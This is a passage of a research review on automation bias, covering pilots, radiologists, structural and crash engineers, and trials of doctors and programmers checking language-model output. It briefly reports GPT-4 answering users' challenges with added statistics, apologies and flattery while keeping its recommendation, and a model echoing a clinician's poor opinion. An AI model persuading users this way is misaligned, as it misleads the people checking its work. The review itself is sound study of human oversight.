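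These results fit a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept well-learned control skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognize abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues could not show that automation caused the weaknesses they found, because they did not test the pilots before their years of flying with automation and had no comparison group that had flown without it.

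About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without the automatic systems. Performance on the thinking tasks was associated with how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was on. The researchers suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills without switching off the automation if they actively follow the computer's work, for example by estimating for themselves when to begin a descent.

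Some manual skills no longer need preserving once technology improves. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He told Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. This reasoning applies less well to judgment, because an expert responsible for catching a tool's errors needs to recognize a wrong answer for as long as the tool can produce one.

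### Why a more reliable tool is harder to watch

Experts who keep their skill may still stop checking for the tool's errors. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers did three cockpit tasks at once on a computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to correct a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

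People caught most of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but missed most of them when it was constant. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures. They could see the faults, but with other work to do they stopped looking at a system that seemed to behave predictably. The experiment explains the problem better than it solves it, because nobody would make a medical tool worse from time to time to keep doctors alert.

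People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later work found that this happens because people give up sooner when targets are rare, often before their eyes have reached the target, and because they want more evidence before they say that something is there.

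In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) trained 24 people without a medical background to recognize one kind of cancer, then showed them 5,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained it. Of the 100 mammograms with cancer, 60 had a red box around the cancer, imitating computer-aided detection, 20 had the box in the wrong place and 20 had no box.

Participants missed about a quarter of the cancers on images without a box, significantly more than a different group missed with no aid when cancers were just as rare. That group judged only 1,000 such images, so boredom may explain part of the difference. But the same participants also missed fewer unboxed cancers in a set where half the images contained one.

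An aid makes the cancers it misses harder to find, because they become rarer among the images it leaves unmarked. One image in 50 across the whole set contained a cancer, but only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box did, or about one in 190. If a better program had left just two cancers unboxed, the rate would have been about one in 1,900. A person could look through hundreds of unmarked images, find nothing, and reasonably decide to spend less time on the next one.

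Patients would still be better off with the better program, but the expert would have almost no chance to learn what its misses look like.

### Short returns to manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested something close to Bainbridge's suggestion of a little hands-on work in each shift. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, people again steered and managed fuel while the computer monitored the engine gauges. Partway through, the computer returned the monitoring task to some of them for a short time, then resumed it. For the others, the computer monitored the gauges throughout.

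All the groups were poor at noticing the system's failures at first. After a period of doing the task manually, people caught significantly more failures than those who had never taken over. Having the computer return the task only to people who had been monitoring poorly also worked, and would spare good monitors the interruption.

This is direct evidence about error detection, because the researchers measured how people performed with the automatic system back on. The benefit lasted for the rest of the experiment, but nobody tested the participants weeks later. The system failed in the same way before and after the manual period, so the experiment does not show whether people became better at noticing other kinds of failure.

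Whether practice without the tool keeps the skill alive also depends on the task. Someone who takes over monitoring a set of gauges has to look at all of them, and can easily keep doing so afterwards. A colonoscopist working without software does not have to search carefully, and if she misses a polyp, she usually does not find out.

### Letting people experience the tool's mistakes

Telling Skitka's students that the tool could fail did little to protect them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing failures would work better.

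In one study, participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Everyone learned that the aid might be wrong, but only some met wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. They still did not check everything they needed to, and the training did not guarantee that they would reject a wrong diagnosis. The people who followed the aid's wrong advice tended to be those who had checked least.

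The benefit may be limited to the kind of failure people have practised. In a related experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) exposed trainees to faults for which the aid raised no alarm. This seems to have made them watch for missing alarms without making them check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. People trained this way may therefore still make commission errors by acting on a wrong diagnosis.

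Bainbridge foresaw that simulators could not prepare people for faults nobody had anticipated. One way around this is to teach checks that don't depend on guessing how the tool will fail. For example, Hanson's engineering students can catch a missing load by adding up the forces on a building, whether the error came from a typing mistake or a fault they have never heard of.

Both of Bahner's experiments tested people soon after training, so they provide little evidence about how an expert would check the tool after seeing it give correct answers for a year. Each correct answer gives the expert a reason to check less, so the effect of a single training course would probably fade.

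### False bombs in real luggage

Airport security repeats the lesson during ordinary work. In threat image projection, software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when she sees a threat, and the computer shows whether it was a test. It also alerts her if she misses a test image.

This makes threats less rare and shows the screener mistakes that she would otherwise never have discovered. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tested the principle in the laboratory. Several other remedies failed to cure the rare-target effect, but short bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback kept people more willing to report a target when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

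The participants had these bursts repeatedly, so the experiment supports regular refreshers rather than a single course. An airport's record of catching inserted threats doesn't show how many real threats its screeners would catch. Screeners may learn to recognize the pictures in the library, or the slightly unnatural way the software places them, and still miss a type of bomb that isn't in the library.

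A hospital could adapt the method by occasionally hiding the software's mark on a known cancer and telling the radiologist afterwards whether she had found it. If the software misses something important in one case in 1,000, a radiologist who reads 50 cases a day will encounter such a miss about every 20 working days and may never learn of it. If the hospital adds one test in every 100 cases, she will encounter a miss roughly every other day and get feedback on nearly all of them.

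The test cases would take up the radiologist's time and might make her trust the software less than it deserves, because it would seem to fail about 11 times as often as it really does. Kunar and colleagues also note that ethical rules keep the number of test cases in real clinics very low, to avoid disturbing readers' normal work. A hospital could avoid part of that problem by running the tests in a separate short session each week, but then the radiologist would know she was being tested.

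## Was it the tool's design or the institutions around it?

A hospital can test its radiologists on hidden cancers without changing the software, but it has to schedule the sessions, pay for the radiologists' time and tell them how they did. Perhaps the tool's design mattered little, and experts in every field kept checking wherever liability, a second reviewer, enough time or quick feedback led them to.

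If institutions matter, experts who use the same tool should check it more carefully in some workplaces than in others. Changing the tool within a single workplace should also change how experts check it, if design matters. Both can be true, and there is evidence for each.

### Three kinds of engineer

In *Technology Choices*, Bailey and Leonardi (2015) asked why people who do broadly similar work use such different technology. Using about a decade of observations and interviews at seven engineering firms, they compared engineers who design buildings, computer chips and cars. For example, a structural engineer in California relied more on paper, while an automotive engineer in India found advanced communication technology essential. They argue that pressures on the whole occupation explain such choices better than personal taste or the technology itself.

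*Minding the Gaps* (2010) compares hardware and structural engineers, who both had to feed one program's output into another. Hardware engineers automated the transfer, while structural engineers left the gaps between programs in place, even though transferring data between them took a lot of time and effort. Managers set their policies to suit the occupation and the industry rather than to use the technology as efficiently as possible.

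An engineer who copies numbers from one program to the next may notice an absurd load, but may also mistype a correct one. The study was about coordination, so it does not show which happens more often. Comparing occupations also cannot isolate one cause, because buildings and chips differ in much more than the rules their designers work under.

Liability could help explain why some experts remained able to catch their tools' errors. According to HPAC Engineering's *The Computer in Engineering* (2013), American judges treat engineers as professionals, whom clients can sue for malpractice, but do not treat programmers or software vendors that way. Laurie and Becker, in *Responsible Use of Computer Technology by Engineers* (2004), call engineers prime targets of claims over computer-related failures. The Texas Lawbook expects courts to face growing pressure to look beyond the professional when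 assigning liability as AI takes over more of the work.

Yet liability has often failed to make people check. The roof of the Hartford Civic Center sagged during construction, and HPAC Engineering reports that the engineers ignored this because they trusted the computer model. They bore full responsibility when the roof collapsed. The Finnish accountants were legally responsible for their clients' tax reports and still sent the reports without examining them.

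The threat of a lawsuit gives people a reason to check a tool's work only if they think the tool might be wrong. Suppose an undetected error would cost an engineer $1 million. If she believes the program gets one design in 1,000 wrong, she would expect skipping the check to cost her $1,000 on average, enough to justify several hours of work, but if she believes it gets one in a million wrong, that expected cost falls to $1.

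Liability may also encourage the wrong kind of checking. If a radiologist dismisses the software's mark on what turns out to be a cancer, a lawyer can use that mark against her, but if she misses a cancer the software didn't mark, she can cite its output in her defense. STRUCTURE magazine's *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* proposes that courts treat an engineer's use of machine learning as a professional service if documents show, among other things, that she systematically verified the output or allowed for its errors. This would give engineers a strong reason to record their checks. But such records can be worthless as evidence of checking. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, recorded the ship's position every hour by copying it from the GPS receiver.

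Competition, however, pushes engineering firms to rely on software. In a 2007 STRUCTURE magazine editorial, an engineer worried about the profession's reliance on computers but admitted that a firm designing today's structures by hand could not compete. Engineers still did most designs by hand in the 1980s, partly because the software was slow. STRUCTURE magazine's *Harnessing the Power of Software Without Losing Sight of Fundamentals* warns that modern programs, which can size a whole building's frame in minutes, are tempting to overburdened engineers on tight deadlines and can make even the most experienced complacent.

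Structural engineers therefore work under both strong liability and time pressure, and mistakes still get through. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Digital reflections* reviewed more than 900 reports to the confidential safety scheme CROSS. Digital processes played a part in 43% of them, and calculation errors accounted for 22%. People choose what to report, so these figures do not show how often engineers make or miss such errors.

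### Crash tests on a screen

*The Lure of the Virtual* (Bailey, Leonardi and Barley, 2012) provides a better comparison because its engineers used the same kind of software in two settings. Between 2003 and 2006, the researchers observed engineers at a large American car maker 163 times, in Michigan and at a new centre in Bangalore, India.

The company's first mathematical crash models represented a car as a few blocks joined by springs. They looked nothing like a real car, and engineers relied on physical tests. By the early 2000s, finite element models produced animations that looked like films of real crashes. Managers began to hope that simulations could replace physical tests, which were slow and expensive.

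The engineers who built the models trusted them less. In one meeting, an engineer showed that moving the engine mounts by 12 millimetres kept them intact in a simulated crash. He warned that the mounts were hard to model and that the welds might not hold, so he wanted a physical test. The manager asked whether they really needed one, since the model showed no problem.

Another engineer found that an airbag hit the dummy harder in his simulation than in the physical test, although his model looked identical to the real truck. He went to the proving ground, sat in the truck and noticed a black smudge on the airbag and residue on the plastic flap that had covered it. He then played the film of the test beside the simulation. In the test, the flap had swung up over a grab bar. He had left the flap out of his model, so the simulated airbag caught under the bar and opened 30 milliseconds late.

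He could not have learned this from the simulation. Engineers call such a comparison with the real object validation, while verification means checking the model's assumptions and equations. Only validation is an independent check. Bailey and colleagues cite interviews by Thornton (2010) in which specialists in finite element analysis named inadequate validation as their most common problem. The specialists blamed it on inexperienced engineers and on managers who wanted to cut costs.

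Over the engineers' objections, the company sent part of the modelling to Bangalore, which had no physical test facilities. The engineers thought that the early steps, such as building the mesh, did not require access to real cars. But parts in the design files often overlapped, and engineers had to decide which overlaps mattered for a particular crash. Those in Michigan knew from examining wrecked vehicles which parts a crash affected. Those in Bangalore had to guess, and they often left overlaps that later ruined the analysis. To save time, one Bangalore engineer modelled half of a truck's fuel system and mirrored it, so the model wrongly had a fuel door on each side.

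This suggests that access to physical tests helped engineers catch errors, regardless of the software's design. However, most of the Indian engineers had also never driven a car, and they could not speak directly to the designers whose parts overlapped. When the problems did not decline, the company built a room in India where engineers could take vehicles apart, and joined other car makers in building a proving ground. Observation of this kind, like an accident inquiry, cannot show what share of errors people caught.

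The case doesn't cleanly separate design from institutions either, because the tool's appearance helped change the institution. Managers cut back on independent checks partly because the animations looked so real. The models had also become more accurate, so some of the extra trust was justified.

Guth (2013), reviewing Paul Leonardi's book *Car Crashes Without Cars*, describes two groups of crash analysts at one company who used the same program, CrashLab, in very different ways. People in the car department talked about it as a way to work faster and more consistently, while those in the truck department presented it as inevitable. The program's design alone cannot explain why the two groups used it so differently.

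### New York's test for a computer program

An institution can also insist on checking a tool before anyone relies on it. In 1970 a structural engineering firm asked New York City's Department of Buildings how to file calculations from its new program for designing beams of steel and concrete. The department suggested that the firm submit sample calculations done by hand alongside the computer's results to show that they matched. Silman (2018) recalls in *Structural Design and Thinking in Approximations* that this became the department's standard procedure and that his firm filed the first nine programs.

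The hand calculations were independent of the program, so they could expose a faulty formula, but they could not protect later projects from an engineer who typed the wrong load or used the program on a beam unlike the samples. The procedure also worked because engineers could still do by hand everything the program did. They cannot do that for many modern buildings, and Silman says that engineers using the old approximate methods could not have analysed such complicated shapes with any confidence.

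### Paid prompts and second readers

American and European breast screening used the same kind of software in very different institutions. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and insurers paid for using computer prompts. The fee presumably rewarded clinics for running the software rather than for catching its mistakes. European programmes generally have two radiologists read each mammogram, so the second may find what the first overlooked.

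Institutions affect how radiologists read mammograms. The American clinics Fenton studied typically recalled 8% or 9% of healthy women, while radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial recalled about 1.5%. That gap is several times larger than the change in the American recall rate when clinics began using the software. But the gap also reflects different decades, patients and equipment, and it concerns false alarms, not the cancers the software missed.

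The countries look more alike on those missed cancers. American radiologists in Taplin's test and British readers in both the older and the 2026 tests found fewer of them when they used the software. Payment can explain why so many American radiologists had prompts on their screens, but not why British readers also found fewer of these cancers. The British readers had made their careers in a double-reading programme, but that did not prevent the drop when they read alone in a test.

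Having a second reader there might have helped, but how much depends on what she sees. In the British experiment that Alberdi and colleagues ran, readers recalled 46% of the unmarked cancers without the software and 21% with it. Suppose that two readers work independently and the clinic recalls every woman whom either of them selects. If both have seen the blank film, the share of these cancers they find is:

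1 − (1 − 0.21)² = 0.38

That is less than the 46% that one reader would find without software. If only the first reader sees the software's output, the two readers together find 57%, and if neither sees it, they find 71%. The real figures would be lower, because two people tend to miss the same difficult cancers. But a clinic that pays for a second reader gets much less protection if she uses the same software, so the value of this institutional safeguard depends on who sees the tool's output.

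### Changing only the tool

Experiments can hold the institution constant and change the design. The flight-planning and blood-bank studies each tested people from one profession, who behaved differently depending on when the computer gave its answer. Regulators and reviewers did not differ among the three groups of pilots, so institutions cannot explain why the pilots who sketched their own routes stayed farther from the storm. Hupse's mammogram study provides an even tighter comparison because the same twelve readers used both designs, and they did better with hidden marks than with ordinary prompts.

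But an experiment holds institutional conditions constant, and those conditions are artificial. There were no passengers on board and no risk of a lawsuit. A design that helps in the laboratory might matter less at an airline where a dispatcher also checks the route, or more where the pilot is in a hurry.

Researchers can test institutional remedies in the same way. Higher rewards made the maze solvers in Vasconcelos's experiments accept fewer wrong suggestions, and Panko's students found more spreadsheet errors in groups than alone. These tasks are too different from flight planning or blood testing to show whether design or institutions have the larger effect in those settings.

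Silman describes a case outside the laboratory in which the tool changed while the profession stayed the same. Engineers of his generation calculated with slide rules, which give the digits of an answer but not the decimal point. The same reading could mean 10, 100 or 1,000, so most engineers estimated the answer before using the slide rule. No building code had to require the estimate, because a slide rule was almost useless without it. A computer supplies the decimal point, so engineers can skip the estimate.

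When Silman reviews younger engineers' drawings, they ask how he spots errors so quickly, and he credits the habit of estimating first. Engineers were responsible for their buildings in both periods, so liability does not explain the change. But Silman also has decades more experience than the engineers he reviews, and his belief that no large mistake could have slipped through in the old days cannot be tested.

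### How soon errors come to light, and how often they occur

Differences between fields may have little to do with either design or institutions, partly because errors come to light much faster in some kinds of work than in others.

| Work | What tends to expose an error | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Crash simulation | A physical test | Until the next test |
| Navigation near land | Landmarks, shallow water or a grounding | Hours |
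| Accounting | Questions from clients or the tax office | Months |
| Breast screening | A cancer diagnosed after a clear result | A year or more |
| Building design | Sagging, cracks or collapse | Months to decades, or never |

The other reason is that some tools make more mistakes. Suppose a crash engineer compares 50 simulations a year with physical tests, and ten of them disagree. Ten times a year she sees a reason to distrust the simulation, while she still remembers how she built the model. If a radiologist reads 10,000 mammograms a year, about 50 will be from women with cancer. If her software misses one in ten of those cancers, and she misses half of the ones it missed, she will learn of two or three such errors a year, each long after she read the film. The engineer will probably check more carefully, even if both face the same liability and have equally well-designed tools.

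This could explain why the car maker's engineers were more sceptical than its managers. The engineers had often seen a simulation disagree with a test and knew that the simulation was usually the one that was wrong. The managers mainly saw the finished animations.

Slow feedback does not always stop experts from checking a tool's results. A building with a weak beam may stand for decades because it never bears its heaviest load, yet many structural engineers still check their results by hand, since they can find an error within minutes by adding up the forces. Quick feedback is also not enough to keep experts checking if the tool rarely fails, as the Royal Majesty's officers found.

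The pattern of a tool's errors can change how people check its output even when the screen and the tasks stay the same, as in Parasuraman's cockpit experiment. This makes comparisons over time hard to interpret. Engineers in 1970 may have checked computer results carefully because the city required it, because they had grown up with slide rules, or because the programs were new and nobody yet had a reason to trust them.

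A better program can also lead engineers to trust its results too much. According to HPAC Engineering, a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers attributed 58% of computer errors to the user, 25% to the software and 13% to the hardware, so even perfect software and hardware would have left most of the errors. An engineer who sees that the program never fails may stop checking its results, even though she is still just as likely to enter the wrong load.

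## How well do experts catch language-model errors?

A structural analysis program does one job, and engineers have had decades to learn how it goes wrong. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text or code in reply to almost any request. A doctor may use the same model to suggest a diagnosis and to draft a letter to the patient, but good diagnoses are little evidence that the letters are accurate.

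A language model's mistakes are also harder to list in advance. Mammography software can miss a cancer or mark healthy tissue. A language model's summary of a patient's record could contain the wrong dose, leave out an allergy or cite an article that does not exist. Adding up the forces exposes many faults in a model of a building, but no single check exposes all of these errors. Users also have little time to learn where a language model tends to fail, because companies keep replacing it. One research team tested doctors with ChatGPT-4o in the summer of 2025 and used ChatGPT-5.1 in its next trial.

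### Questioning the tool

Unlike mammography software, a language model can produce reasons for its answer on request, even when the answer is wrong. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, its replies added statistics and arguments, and later apologies and flattery, but did not change the recommendation. The consultants were therefore checking GPT-4's answer with evidence that GPT-4 had supplied.

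A model can also repeat the user's mistake. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave a model patient cases alone, with an expert's opinion, or with a poor opinion, and its advice changed depending on which it received. So a doctor who types in her suspected diagnosis may learn very little if the model agrees. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had the same weakness when it compared two positions that came from the same compass.

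Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent text makes people trust wrong answers more. People can be misled without fluent text. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, the supposed AI gave only a category for each image, yet very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the category was wrong.

In some fields the model also outperforms its user. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A doctor using a model that outperforms her can still catch some of its errors, but she also has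 many chances to overrule it when it is right.

### Doctors who received wrong answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering a question alone, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

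The published counts make it possible to separate the questions CORA got right from those it got wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before | Physicians right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians' accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points, compared with seven in the dermatology data that Liu reanalysed. They finished with the right answer on 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong answer on 67 where it was right. They would have scored higher, at 87.5%, if they had accepted all of CORA's answers. This is a concern for anyone who relies on experts as a safeguard, although a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient.

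The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. In 48 decisions, a physician started out right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues think the physicians often missed the difference. But the numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's.

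In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, Qazi and colleagues used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of six recommendations. Physicians who also saw a warning cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, so physicians without the cue evidently made some avoidable mistakes. The trial had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

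In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The errors in the output were GPT-4's own rather than planted. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone. Neither a diagnosis with little or no explanation nor a ranked list of five diagnoses clearly improved scores.

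Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists recognize its errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with seeing a list of diagnoses. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time if it headed a list and about 30% of the time if they saw the reasoning. But radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation also repeated the error only 25% to 31% of the time. The reasoning probably helped mainly because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps, 80% of the time instead of 75%, and because radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept its correct answers. The model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so these rates are all imprecise.

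Physicians' experience may affect how much they need a model's correct answers more than how well they resist its wrong ones. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians to diagnose five cases of rare blood disease each, first alone and then with suggestions from ChatGPT-o1. The less experienced physicians improved, but the specialists did not. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's ten suggestions, physicians often failed to improve or did worse than before.

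Training in AI's weaknesses does not seem to be enough protection either. In their earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

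If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points. However, the comparison group received correct advice on every case, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of correct advice that the first group missed. How much of the gap came from being misled cannot be determined from the trial.

Doctors also let many errors through in a more routine task. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately. As with the audit forms that arrive filled in with last year's ratings, the doctor can send a draft without working out what she would have written.

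### Distrust among code reviewers

Programmers increasingly review code that a model has written. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) show in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* why distrusting AI is not enough on its own to help reviewers catch more of its errors. They asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, they told participants that a person had written one repair and an AI the other, and let them choose again.

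Models had written both repairs, but some participants switched to the one they believed was human, and a few admitted that this was their reason. They had not found a fault in the code, and someone who rejects code because it is labelled as AI-written will reject good repairs as readily as bad ones.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of programmers as they reviewed human-written code with planted faults. Some passages were falsely labeled as AI-generated. The label made reviewers spend more time, but they did not scrutinize the code more closely.

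How reviewers use their time probably matters more than how much of it they have. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that developers who read AI-written code carefully reported less often accepting code that turned out to have a bug. This is only a correlation, and better programmers may both read more carefully and give the AI safer tasks.

### Learning a skill with the model's help

Unlike the experiments so far, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested people who were still learning the skill they needed. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for handling several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and half the participants had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

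The engineers with the assistant scored 50% and those without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that published the research. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the engineers with the assistant by how they had used it.

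| How engineers used the assistant | Number | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked one or two questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
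| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 engineers in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without an assistant, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use a model without giving up their understanding, but the engineers chose their own styles, and those keener to learn may have chosen to ask questions. The best-scoring style had only two users.

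In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the engineer Sean Goedecke questions whether the result proves that AI makes people slower and less capable. The result doesn't show skill erosion, because these engineers had no skill with Trio to lose. They were more like Amy and Mary at the Finnish accounting firm, who never fully learned the work. The quiz also came straight after the task, so we don't know whether the gap would last.

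A second experiment found a similar loss of understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple game as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent built better games but understood their own code much less. Those who pasted the instructions straight into the agent, or accepted its edits automatically, tended to understand the least.

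With the agent, novices also produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students, but they understood less of it. A manager who saw only the finished code could not tell which students could spot a mistake in it. AccComp's managers could not tell this about their own staff either until they withdrew their program.

### What workers report

Evidence about experienced workers over longer periods comes mainly from surveys. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The workers also described their thinking shifting from producing material to verifying it and fitting it into their work.

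These are self-reports, and people judge their own checking badly, as Casner's pilots and Skitka's students did. The reports also don't show whether anyone missed an error. A worker who trusts the AI with an easy task and thinks little about it may be right to do so.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they stepped through code line by line to understand it less often, and lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often. Yet they reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs. They may have found other ways to catch errors, perhaps by asking the AI, or they may have missed errors without realizing it.

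### When the model catches the expert's errors

A model can also help experts notice their own mistakes. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads clinicians' notes as they type and flags possible problems. One clinical officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. After the tool checked her work, she sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She told a reporter that she would have missed the defect without the tool (Michigan Public, 2026).

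Devex reports that Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model, studied nearly 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. According to their study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), Penda had to fit the tool to clinicians' work and actively encourage them to use it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. According to epocrates, reviewers who did not know which officers had the AI tool judged that officers with it made more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

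Both studies measured how often clinicians' final decisions were sound, not how well clinicians caught the tool's errors. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts safe and appropriate, which could leave almost 100 that a clinician needed to recognize and ignore.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians using a language model do better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but they do not reliably beat the model alone.

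### Would a better model change the results?

Newer models have surpassed all those used in these experiments. The consultants, Goh's doctors and Spitzer's radiologists had GPT-4, the Kenyan clinicians had GPT-4o, and CORA used Llama-4 Scout, chosen partly because a hospital could run it on its own computers. Chanda and colleagues also tested CORA without physicians, and GPT-5 answered 93% of their multiple-choice questions correctly. Current models would presumably make fewer of the mistakes that the physicians faced.

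Results with planted errors depend less on which model was used, because the researchers chose the errors. A doctor who accepts a planted error in ChatGPT-4o's advice might accept the same error more readily from a better model, since she would have more reason to trust it.

The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Yu and colleagues compared seven models' diagnoses with those doctors had made when the same patients were admitted to hospital. The models tended to fail on cases that doctors also found difficult, and did worst on diseases whose records contained few words pointing to the diagnosis. In Chanda's study, physicians working alone correctly answered 73% of the questions CORA got right but only 52% of those it got wrong. If better models mainly eliminate the easy mistakes, experts will face fewer errors but be less able to recognize them.

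That is an inference from how hard the cases were. The models' failures did not match the doctors' exactly, and sometimes a doctor was entirely right when the model was wrong. An improved model might also keep making a few strange mistakes that any expert would notice.

Patients could still benefit, as they could from better mammography software. If doctors miss eight of an older model's errors in every 100 cases, a newer model that is wrong in only three would be safer even if doctors caught none of its errors, although their checking would then protect no one from them.

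A better model could also make it harder for new experts to learn. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the engineers who worked without AI ran into more errors than those with the assistant, and the researchers think fixing those errors taught them to debug. An assistant that writes cleaner code leaves a beginner with fewer errors to practise on.

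## Which protective features can be built into language-model assistance?

Better models will leave experts fewer errors to learn from, so the protection has to come from how people use the models. Designers can copy most of the features that helped users of older tools, but some work differently with a language model. For example, a doctor's opinion can change a language model's answer, whereas a blood-bank technologist's opinion could not change the rules of the program that commented on her work.

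### The model as critic

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the doctor or the model should go first. They gave 70 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to work as a partner. In one group, 27 doctors could see the model's diagnoses before they gave their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, using references such as PubMed, and then pasted their answers into the model. The model gave its own analysis, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and commented on each diagnosis.

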